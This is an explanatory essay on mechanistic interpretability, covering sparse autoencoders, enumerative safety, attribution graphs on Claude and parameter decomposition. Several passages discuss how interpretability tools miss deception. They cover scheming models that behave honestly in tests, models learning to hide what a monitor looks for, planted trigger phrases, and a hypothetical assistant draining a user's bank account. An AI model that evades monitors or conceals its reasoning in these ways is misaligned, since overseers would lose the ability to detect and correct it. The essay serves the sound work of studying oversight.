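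Roon had predicted that the news would make even Yudkowsky less pessimistic. IBTimes UK reports that Yudkowsky replied with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions. Mowshowitz thought Yudkowsky had slightly lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. So small a change fits the standard in Yudkowsky's KANSI proposal, which required builders to follow an AI's reasoning while it worked. The essay gives builders a better idea of what many of a network's parts respond to, but they would still have to work out the reasoning.

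The most detailed reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), concerns scale. It tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from the companion paper. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families that don't use mixture-of-experts, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

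inneratom-ai also found that the companion paper's figure of 7.8% of activations kept leaves out a block of neurons that every token passes through. With that block included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, or 12% if the researchers ranked all the neurons together. The group has not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

### From readable neurons to a known algorithm

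If Cammarata is even mostly right, there is one less reason to think the known-algorithm condition is out of reach. Arbital's wording required people to know a system's representations as well as its algorithms. Olah compares neural networks to compiled software, and in that comparison readable neurons would give people the names of many variables. Reading the network's own neurons would also avoid the risk that a second network, used to find features, finds some that the first doesn't use.

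Researchers can know a network's variables without knowing the procedure that uses them. In the small networks for modular addition and group multiplication, they could describe most of the neurons well before they could explain how the neurons worked together. Those networks had at most a few hundred neurons, and each performed one well-understood task.

Cammarata expects the gap to close as the work proceeds. He compares a network to a crossword, in which every answer limits what its neighbours can be. Larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, so he thinks explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts people care about most. He calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative". The figures from inneratom-ai count against it to some extent, because an account of how the largest Gemma 3 model chooses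 a single token would have to cover about 286,000 activations and their interactions. Even with a perfect one-sentence description of each activation, nobody could follow the reasoning without a much shorter account of what they do together.

Some superposition would remain even if every neuron had one meaning. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, and they all add their outputs to the same running total of 1,600 numbers. A 1,600-dimensional space can hold only 1,600 directions at right angles to each other, so the outputs have to overlap. As in the pentagon, later layers then have to detect which contributions are present from a total that mixes them. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that people can often read these outputs anyway. A complete account would also have to cover when the overlap causes errors.

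Coverage is a problem for the same reason. Removing weak activations, as Tigges and colleagues did, changes the average loss modestly, but an average over ordinary text can hide a large effect on a rare input. The Goodfire results are strongest for the largest activations, but the known-algorithm condition has to cover whatever affects the network's important decisions.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, set the Goodfire findings against the original reasons for this kind of research, which included anticipating harmful behaviour before it appears. The descriptions do pass a version of the prediction test, since agents could use them to write text that activated a neuron more strongly than any the researchers had seen. But the prediction is about one neuron. To forecast what a model would do in an unfamiliar situation, researchers would have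 to know which neurons would be active together and what would follow from that.

Readable neurons can be useful before anyone knows the whole algorithm. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how.

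## Would a complete list of features be enough?

If people could name every feature in a network, they might be able to say what the network will never do. Researchers at Anthropic have hoped for this since at least 2022. Their proposal, enumerative safety, is to list all of a model's features and, if none would produce a given behavior, conclude that the model cannot produce it.

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, wanted interpretability to support claims like "a model will never lie". He was worried about the worst case on unfamiliar kinds of input, whereas machine learning usually deals with average performance on familiar ones. Testing can't establish such a claim, because it shows only what a model did on the inputs somebody tried, and nobody can try every input to a language model. But a model has a limited number of parts, so with a complete set of features, people could go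 through the parts instead of the inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* adds that this might catch "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody had thought to test for.

A restaurant inspector could reason in the same way. If a kitchen contains no peanuts, no order can produce a dish with peanuts, so the inspector doesn't have to taste everything on the menu. This conclusion holds only if the inspector has opened every cupboard and the labels on the jars are correct. The method also requires the danger to lie in a single item. Bleach and ammonia are ordinary cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when mixed, and a search for poisonous gas would find neither of them.

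Enumerative safety assumes that the list of features is complete, that the labels are right, and that any danger is visible in individual features. Evidence against any of these assumptions bears on whether a list of features could meet the known-algorithm condition. It does not refute anything Olah claimed to have shown, since he called the idea vague and highly speculative.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

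To find the directions of overlapping features, researchers have usually trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, described a standard version. Let *x* be the list of activations at one point in the model. The autoencoder first calculates how active each entry *i* is:

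fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights and cᵢ is a constant. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild *x* by adding up the entries' directions, dᵢ, in proportion to their activity:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

If every direction has length 1, the loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second penalizes activity, with weight λ, and keeps most entries at zero on any one input. After training, people or language models label each entry from the texts that activate it.

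The penalty makes the readings slightly too low. Suppose one entry points exactly along *x* and its true strength is 1. Training then minimises (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the reading and λf is the penalty. The sum is smallest when f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the reading is 0.9. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* most active entries on each input, a variant known as TopK.

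### The dictionaries of 2024

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI applied the method to commercial models. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues trained one on a late layer of GPT-4. Many entries were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Model | Entries | Dead | Live entries |
|---|---|---|---|
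| Claude 3 Sonnet | About 1 million | 2% | About 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | About 4 million | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | About 34 million | 65% | About 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | About 15 million |

One dictionary entry in Claude was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When they fixed the entry's activation at ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another entry responded to many kinds of programming error, such as division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising its activation made Claude report an error in correct code, and lowering it made Claude overlook a real one. These experiments are good evidence that at least some entries correspond to something the model uses.

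To measure what a dictionary misses, researchers replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and run the rest of the model. With OpenAI's dictionary in place at one layer, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

The same dictionary scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the increase in loss from using the rebuilt activations with the increase from setting all the activations to zero. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2, but rises to 12 with zeros and 2.18 with the dictionary. The dictionary has then recovered 98.2% of the difference between 12 and 2. Zeros raise the loss so much that even a poor copy scores well, and a dictionary can score 98% while losing much of the ability a language model gained in training. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred the comparison with computing power.

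### What the lists left out

Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs and dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. Each of their three dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in Claude's activations unexplained.

Most of the concepts without a feature were rare. As a rough rule, a dictionary with *N* live features was more likely than not to include a concept that made up at least one part in *N* of the training text. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live features. This is a particular problem for safety because a dangerous mechanism might depend on something much rarer, such as a secret phrase planted in the training data.

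Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full list of features. Finding all the features in every layer with their methods would have taken much more computing power than training Claude did. They considered this untenable and called for more efficient algorithms.

Larger dictionaries might not remove all the error either. Gao and colleagues got the best fit to their measurements by assuming that the error levels off above zero as dictionaries grow. The remainder could be noise, which a list could safely ignore. It could also be structure that a sum of a few features can't describe, and then even the largest dictionary of this kind would be incomplete.

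An error of zero wouldn't show that a list was good, either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with only one active entry, by having a separate entry for each activation. Such a dictionary would completely fail the compression test despite passing the coverage test.

### Different lists from the same model

If a dictionary contained the features a model really uses, retraining the dictionary from different random weights should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this because listing all of a model's features seemed to depend on it. They paired the entries of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if its directions were closely similar in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of the entries were shared for the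 small model Pythia 160M, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B.

Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear meanings. For example, one run produced an entry for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the entry paired with it in another run responded to fragments of words. Someone with only the second dictionary would not have known the first entry was missing. Longer training made the dictionaries more similar, but larger dictionaries were less similar.

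Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reported more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features were either stable, reappearing nearly always, or unstable, reappearing almost never. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to superficial patterns such as punctuation or parts of words.

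As a group, the unstable features also covered much the same region of the model's activations in each run. Similarly, two surveyors who use different axes will record different coordinates for the same field, though both maps are correct. This counters the suspicion that unstable features are only noise. It helps enumerative safety less, because that depends on reading features one at a time. The unstable features could also matter on rare inputs.

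The usual quality scores can hide this instability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data from the open model Gemma-2-2B. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% of the features matched closely. The paper also proves that, with enough data, two dictionaries will converge on the same features under certain conditions, including that there is a single best set of features to find.

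### No natural size for a feature

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give reasons to doubt that such a set exists. They define canonical units as unique, complete and indivisible. They compared dictionaries of different sizes, including eight for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 entries. Adding certain entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved its reconstructions of the network's activations, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. But entries in large dictionaries were often divisible. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on a dictionary's directions, an entry for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

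The loss encourages such combinations. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as two directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. With a separate dictionary entry for each, the penalty for a blue square is 2λ. A single "blue square" entry, pointing halfway between the two directions, can rebuild the same activation with a strength of √2 and a penalty of only about 1.41λ. In an example from Leask and colleagues, six entries would cover three colours and three shapes, but a larger dictionary might have nine, one for each coloured shape. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, there would be 200 separate entries or 10,000 combined ones.

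Large dictionaries also divide broad features into narrower ones. A San Francisco feature in the smallest Claude dictionary became two features in the next and eleven in the largest. The number of features in a model therefore depends partly on the dictionary size researchers choose.

More than one list of features can be complete, just as two surveyors can use different axes to map the same field. But the choice of features can affect whether a reader notices a danger. One list might have an entry for poisoning a reservoir, while another covers the same activations with separate entries for poison, reservoirs and planning. The first list would alarm anyone who read it. The second might not, because a model would need features for all three just to write detective stories.

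### What a good label shows

Researchers commonly score a feature's label, like a neuron's, by how well a language model can use it to predict activity. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this scoring to networks with random weights, which have no learned algorithm to find. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. In many cases, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

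A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so a feature can track a particular word and have an accurate label. When Heap and colleagues, as a control, replaced every word with fresh random numbers each time it occurred, the scores fell to about chance.

Heap and colleagues did find that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of words, while features in random networks still responded to only one or a few. Their results show that a label can fit a feature's activity well even if the feature has nothing to do with what the network learned. The researchers do not say that dictionaries of trained models are meaningless.

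Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well, although the feature was inactive on most uses of the word.

For enumerative safety, the worst mistake would be a feature that stays inactive when its concept is present. Templeton and colleagues could show that when certain features were strongly active, the text nearly always matched their labels, but they had more difficulty measuring how reliably a feature became active when the text matched its label. Paulo and Belrose mention a known problem of this kind, in which a feature for words beginning with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a separate lion feature has absorbed that case. A "deception" feature with a few such exceptions could look perfect in most tests and still miss an important case of deception.

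### Practical results and better methods

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in March 2025, tested whether a flawed list could still be useful in practice. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were missing from the training data. Classifiers based on dictionary features did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among others.

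The researchers in this test already knew what they wanted to detect, which suits a probe. Defenders of sparse autoencoders think the method's strength is finding things nobody was looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

A case from Templeton and colleagues supports them. They asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude said it had, although its architecture makes that impossible. Among the features active just before the answer, they found one for inner conflict. When they increased that feature's activation, Claude named the word and explained that it could not forget it. The researchers wrote that they might not have predicted this feature's involvement, so they probably would not have trained a probe for it. An auditor benefits from a dictionary that reveals some unexpected features,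 but enumerative safety requires one that reveals all of them.

The dictionaries have improved. Ghosh and colleagues tested four kinds, including Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones to keep broad features alongside narrow ones. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many runs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. This dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and rebuilt activations almost as well. But *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy in the features these methods find.

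Two other variants change what a dictionary describes. A crosscoder uses one dictionary for several layers, which helps when a model spreads a feature across them. A transcoder predicts the output of a block of neurons from the block's input, so its dictionary entries describe a step in the computation instead of the activations at one point.

In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic went back to analyzing neurons, which makes the first premise much easier to meet. A list of a network's neurons has no copying error and is the same every time somebody makes it. *Toy Models of Superposition* had already pointed out that without superposition, people could enumerate features by enumerating neurons. The labels would still be incomplete, since the recent descriptions mainly cover strong activations, and attention would need a separate account. Even if researchers solved these problems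 and had an accurate label for every part of a network, they would still need the third premise.

### Harmless parts and harmful plans

Even the simplest use of a complete list, checking that it contains no feature for deception, would not work for a capable model. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries had features for deception, for hiding one's strength while biding one's time, and for biological weapons. A model trained on a wide range of text would almost certainly have such features, because it needs to represent lying to summarise *Othello* or recognise a fraudulent email. Templeton and colleagues warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

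*Toy Models of Superposition* anticipated this problem in a footnote. It said that models would probably represent unsavoury behaviour, and suggested a more limited claim, that the features for deceptive behaviour play no part in certain circuits. That claim depends on what the features are connected to, which a list does not record.

Neel Nanda raised the opposite problem in response to Cammarata's essay, that a harmful plan might use no alarming features. Suppose an AI assistant has features for finding passwords in old messages, noticing that its user is on holiday, transferring money and writing in the user's style. A good assistant might need all of these, but an assistant could also use them together, in the right order, to empty the user's bank account.

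Adding the combinations to the list can't solve this, because there are too many of them. The 34 million entries in Claude's largest dictionary form about 580 trillion pairs, and checking one pair per second would take about 18 million years. Even the 12 million live entries form about 72 trillion pairs. A plan like the one above involves at least four features, and there are even more possible groups of four.

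Defenders can answer that hardly any of these combinations occur. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token in Claude, and a computer could easily check the resulting pairs, fewer than 45,000, as the model runs. Checking them then is a reasonable way to monitor the model, but it gives up the main attraction of enumerative safety, which was to know about behaviour before it occurs. To say in advance which features will never be active together, researchers need to know what activates each one.

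Olah has a different reason for optimism, which is that features often come in families. Some language models seem to have features of the form "word X in language Y". With 10,000 words and 100 languages, there would be a million such features, but one sentence would describe them all. He compares this to a large database, which people can understand from its structure without reading every entry. If most features belong to families, a list could be far easier to grasp than its length suggests. The combinations could also be easier to group, although somebody would still have to work out what each kind does.

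Combinations of features also make it harder to say that a list lacks a concept. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. A model could therefore represent something dangerous without a single feature for it.

The small networks that do modular addition show most clearly why a list of features isn't an algorithm. The clock and pizza networks both represent numbers as points on circles, so their embeddings could have the same list of features. But only the pizza method is weak when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on a circle. Even a perfectly labelled list of the circles would not show which network had this weakness, so researchers had to work out what each network does with them.

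## How much of a large language model has been explained?

Small addition networks have few enough weights for researchers to study how each network uses its features. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that researchers might be getting close to doing the same for much larger models. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely. Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably find most kinds of problem in a model, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers could scan a model, train it to correct what they found and scan it again.

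Amodei expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei considered the work urgent because he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

A scan like this would not have to meet the known-algorithm condition, just as an MRI can reveal a brain tumour to a doctor who doesn't know how the brain produces speech. But Amodei's evidence of progress came from the more ambitious work on features and circuits, and by his own figures most of that work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If the total were a billion, Anthropic had found about 3% of them, or about 1% counting only the live entries. Researchers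 had traced a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

### Tracing a single answer

Anthropic had published its method for finding these circuits a month earlier. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

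The researchers first build a replacement model, which keeps Claude's attention layers but swaps its neurons for a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder is a dictionary of 30 million features. Each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later layer. About 235 features are active on an average token.

The replacement often gives different answers from the original. In tests on a smaller model with 18 layers, the two agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of prompts, after the researchers had left out prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. To study a prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction, called an error node, wherever the replacement's activations differ from Claude's. They also copy Claude's attention patterns instead of having the replacement calculate its own. The corrected replacement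 then produces exactly Claude's output on that prompt, but the researchers cannot interpret the error nodes.

Next, they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the words of the prompt, the active features and the error nodes lead to the output. The strength of each link is a simple product:

contribution of *s* to *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1 to that feature's input. A feature's total input is the sum of all the contributions it receives. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers remove the nodes that matter least and group the others by meaning.

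One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The graph shows that Claude works out the answer in two steps rather than only recalling a similar sentence. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" separately activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features then together activate features for saying "Austin". Claude also uses a shortcut that skips Texas.

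The graph describes the replacement, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capital-naming ones, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming features made Claude give answers that were not capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Claude uses an intermediate step that represents the state.

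The method also revealed some planning. When Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers changed these features, the second line ended in a different word. Yudkowsky's builders would have wanted to see this kind of intermediate thought. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

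### Three-quarters of the prompts

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts, published the successes, and think that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of Claude's mechanisms, so the figure does not measure how much of the model they explained.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how much individual graphs leave out. In an example from the 18-layer model, they could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt, while the other 39% started at error nodes. Simplifying a graph enough to read it loses more. A graph for an acronym scored 0.87 for completeness with 236 nodes, but 0.58 with 27.

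Copying the attention patterns leaves another gap, because the graph can't explain those patterns. When Claude uses induction to follow a second "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why Claude attended to that word. Similarly, when Claude correctly chose 1945 in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed it copying the letter of the right option, but not how it identified that option.

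An inactive feature can matter too. Claude has "can't answer" features that other features switch off when Claude recognises a name. To explain why Claude invents an answer, researchers have to know why these features were inactive, but the graphs include only active features by default.

Error nodes are most troublesome on unusual inputs. In one test, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This didn't surprise them, because they had trained the transcoder on ordinary text. But people who monitor an AI for safety especially need to understand it when someone is trying to trick it.

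The graphs also may not describe the steps Claude takes. When the researchers made the same change to the original model and its corrected replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for identifying which groups of features matter than for measuring exactly how much each one contributes.

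### Splitting the weights

A transcoder replaces a network's neurons with different components that approximate their output, so it can reach the same activations by different steps. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by splitting the network's own weights into parts.

Suppose that a layer receives two numbers and multiplies them by a grid of four weights, with 3 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 3 in the bottom row. The grid is the sum of two simpler ones:

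[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The first part's output depends only on the sum of the inputs, and the second part's only on their difference. For the input (1, 1), the second part contributes nothing and the first produces the whole output, (4, 4). For (1, −1), only the second part contributes. All four of the original weights are used in both calculations, so examining them one by one would not reveal this division. The grid could also be split into its two rows, but both inputs would then need both parts. Parameter decomposition looks for a split in which each input needs as few parts as possible.

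In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They divided each grid of weights into simple parts like these, allowing more parts than the grid has rows or columns so that the method could handle superposition. On every input, the network should behave normally when they remove any combination of the parts it supposedly doesn't need for that input.

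Bushnaq and colleagues wanted this to hold for any combination because two errors can cancel out. If one supposedly unnecessary part adds 5 to a result and another subtracts 5, removing both has no effect, but removing only one shows that the explanation is wrong. An earlier method removed parts at random. They instead use an adversary, a procedure that searches for the most damaging removals. This resembles the worst-case approach of compact proofs, but it gives no guarantee because the search could miss those removals.

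Many of the parts had recognisable jobs. One pair worked together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The method also found computations that involve several attention heads at once, which are hard to see when researchers study each head separately. The parts were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, and less likely to split one concept into several. The researchers also used their understanding to edit the weights by hand, which changed how the model predicts emotions. This partly meets Soares's test of rebuilding a component, although editing a part is easier than writing it from scratch.

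The parts and a remainder add up to the original weights, so the decomposition includes every weight, but people may not understand every part or how the parts work together. The model is also tiny by current standards. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the approach to Qwen-3-8B, which has about 120 times as many weights. They require each part to read or write identifiable features in the model's activations, which narrows the many possible ways to split the weights. They check the decomposition at the weight matrix being split, which makes the method easier to scale, but errors too small to notice at one matrix could add up across the network.

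Cao and colleagues used the parts their method found to recover mechanisms behind a well-known circuit for identifying indirect objects. This circuit helps a model complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their method can therefore find a known mechanism in a fairly large model, but this result explains only one behaviour.

### Sums without a tidy algorithm

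Better tools can recover a neat algorithm only if the network has one. Arithmetic is a good place to look, since people know several neat algorithms for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models with 6 to 70 billion weights. They asked whether the models calculate as children learn to or recall sums from their training data, and concluded that the models do neither.

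In Llama3-8B, the model the researchers examined most closely, a few attention heads copy an arithmetic problem's two numbers and its operation to the final position. Neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. A circuit made of these parts reproduced 96% of the model's performance on problems it had answered correctly. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, accounted for most of those later layers' contribution to the answer.

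Each of these neurons applies a partial rule. For 226 − 68, one relevant neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when one of the inputs lies in a certain range. Together, such rules could settle on an answer. If one favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers from 140 to 160, and a third favours numbers ending in 8, only 158 satisfies them all. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to recognisable types of rule.

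Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that estimates the total as roughly 92 and another that computes the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, Claude answered 98, as though it were adding 9 and 9 in the final column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The explanation identifies the main paths but does not reliably predict what happens when one of them is disrupted.

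Whether these rules amount to an algorithm depends partly on how "algorithm" is defined. The clock network also combines several comparisons that would be unreliable alone, and most people would call its method an algorithm. But its comparisons all have the same form, so a single formula describes them. The rules in Llama3-8B vary much more, and about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to that operation.

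Researchers may have missed a tidier description. Ameisen and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers partly by their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. This fits a version of the clock algorithm, and many of Claude's features look like parts of it. Others, such as a feature for answers that begin with 95, do not fit its pattern of repeating waves.

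Nikankin and colleagues also found that the rules appear early in training and develop gradually. The modular addition network eventually switched from memorised answers to a general method, but these language models showed no sign of a similar switch from partial rules to a cleaner procedure. This weakens the hope that a model's skills will usually turn out to be short programs. However, addition in a single step is only one skill, and a model that writes out its working may use a more orderly method.

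### Why a full description must be long

A complete description of a model would have to include the facts it stores, even if all its procedures were simple. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per weight, if each fact appears often enough in training. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 16 billion bits.

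No notation can make this short. There are at most 2ⁿ different descriptions of *n* bits. If a model could have learned any of 2 to the power of 16 billion different sets of facts, most of those sets need a description of nearly 16 billion bits or more. English text carries very roughly one bit of information per letter, so such a description would fill about 32,000 books of half a million letters each. Reading them at a book a day would take about 88 years. The largest models have far more than 8 billion weights.

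One could argue that people need to understand only a language model's mechanisms, just as an engineer can understand a database program without reading its records. If language models kept their mechanisms separate from their facts, a short account could explain how they look things up and reason, without listing the facts.

The Dallas experiment partly supports this reply. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model gave California's capital, so the same circuit seems to handle different states. But when they inserted places that were not US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that those features may fit less naturally into the circuit. The circuit may therefore be less general than a database's lookup procedure, which treats every entry the same way.

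Arithmetic is a harder case for the reply. Claude has features that look up the final digit when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This is both a stored fact and part of the procedure for addition. A description of the machinery that left out such facts would omit most of the method. The boundary between facts and procedure may also be unclear in language. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Each feature for saying "during" covered only some of the contexts.

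Leaving out the facts would greatly reduce what people have to read, but researchers would also need a reliable way to separate the facts from the parts of the network that control its behaviour. A database keeps its records separate from its code, so an engineer can normally be confident that a customer's address won't change how the program runs. A neural network stores both in its weights. A phrase that somebody planted during training might look like another piece of trivia and still change how the model behaves.

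### Google DeepMind's change of course

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the leading teams in the field, had stopped treating full reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had turned to "pragmatic interpretability", which meant working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choosing those where its skills gave it an advantage, and judging its progress by experiment. The team had published disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in March of that year.

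The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a wider loss of confidence, in which researchers gave up on finding a single technique that would do everything. It says the field became exciting again as they tried a greater variety of methods.

### Gao's defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 dictionary, gave a personal reply in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He argues that mechanistic understanding is most valuable when two explanations of a model predict the same behaviour. For example, a secretly scheming model might behave just like an honest one during tests. He compares behavioural testing to finding a bug by making a program print occasional messages, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the program as it runs.

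Gao also wants knowledge that will still apply to future systems, which may be very different from today's. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. He thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that their supporters are hoping they last long enough. A commenter who agreed with him added that if developers use a monitor's signals in training, models may learn to hide what the monitor looks for.

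Gao accepts that nobody has a rigorous definition of full understanding, but thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. He says every current method scores zero on the strictest tests available, so researchers have to use weaker tests and gradually raise the standard. As evidence of progress, he points to the circuit for indirect objects. In 2022, researchers needed over two dozen attention heads to describe it, each with 64 channels, and did not attempt to explain the neurons. OpenAI's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did so in new models that it had trained to be simple, so the result is not directly comparable with one from an ordinary model.

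Gao's next goal is an interpretable GPT-1, a 2018 model with about 117 million weights. Even the ambitious side of the debate is therefore aiming, for now, at a model that is tiny compared with those on the market.

Another commenter thought the goal was probably impossible, because no person could hold in mind all the detail that a model has learned about the world. The commenter then considered an easier goal, in which people answer one question at a time and can look up whatever is relevant. But to be sure of an answer, people would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter had once hoped that approximate arguments would be enough, but had become less optimistic because of how networks behave in experiments. For instance, when researchers remove one part of a network, later parts sometimes compensate, which makes the removed part look less important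 than it was.

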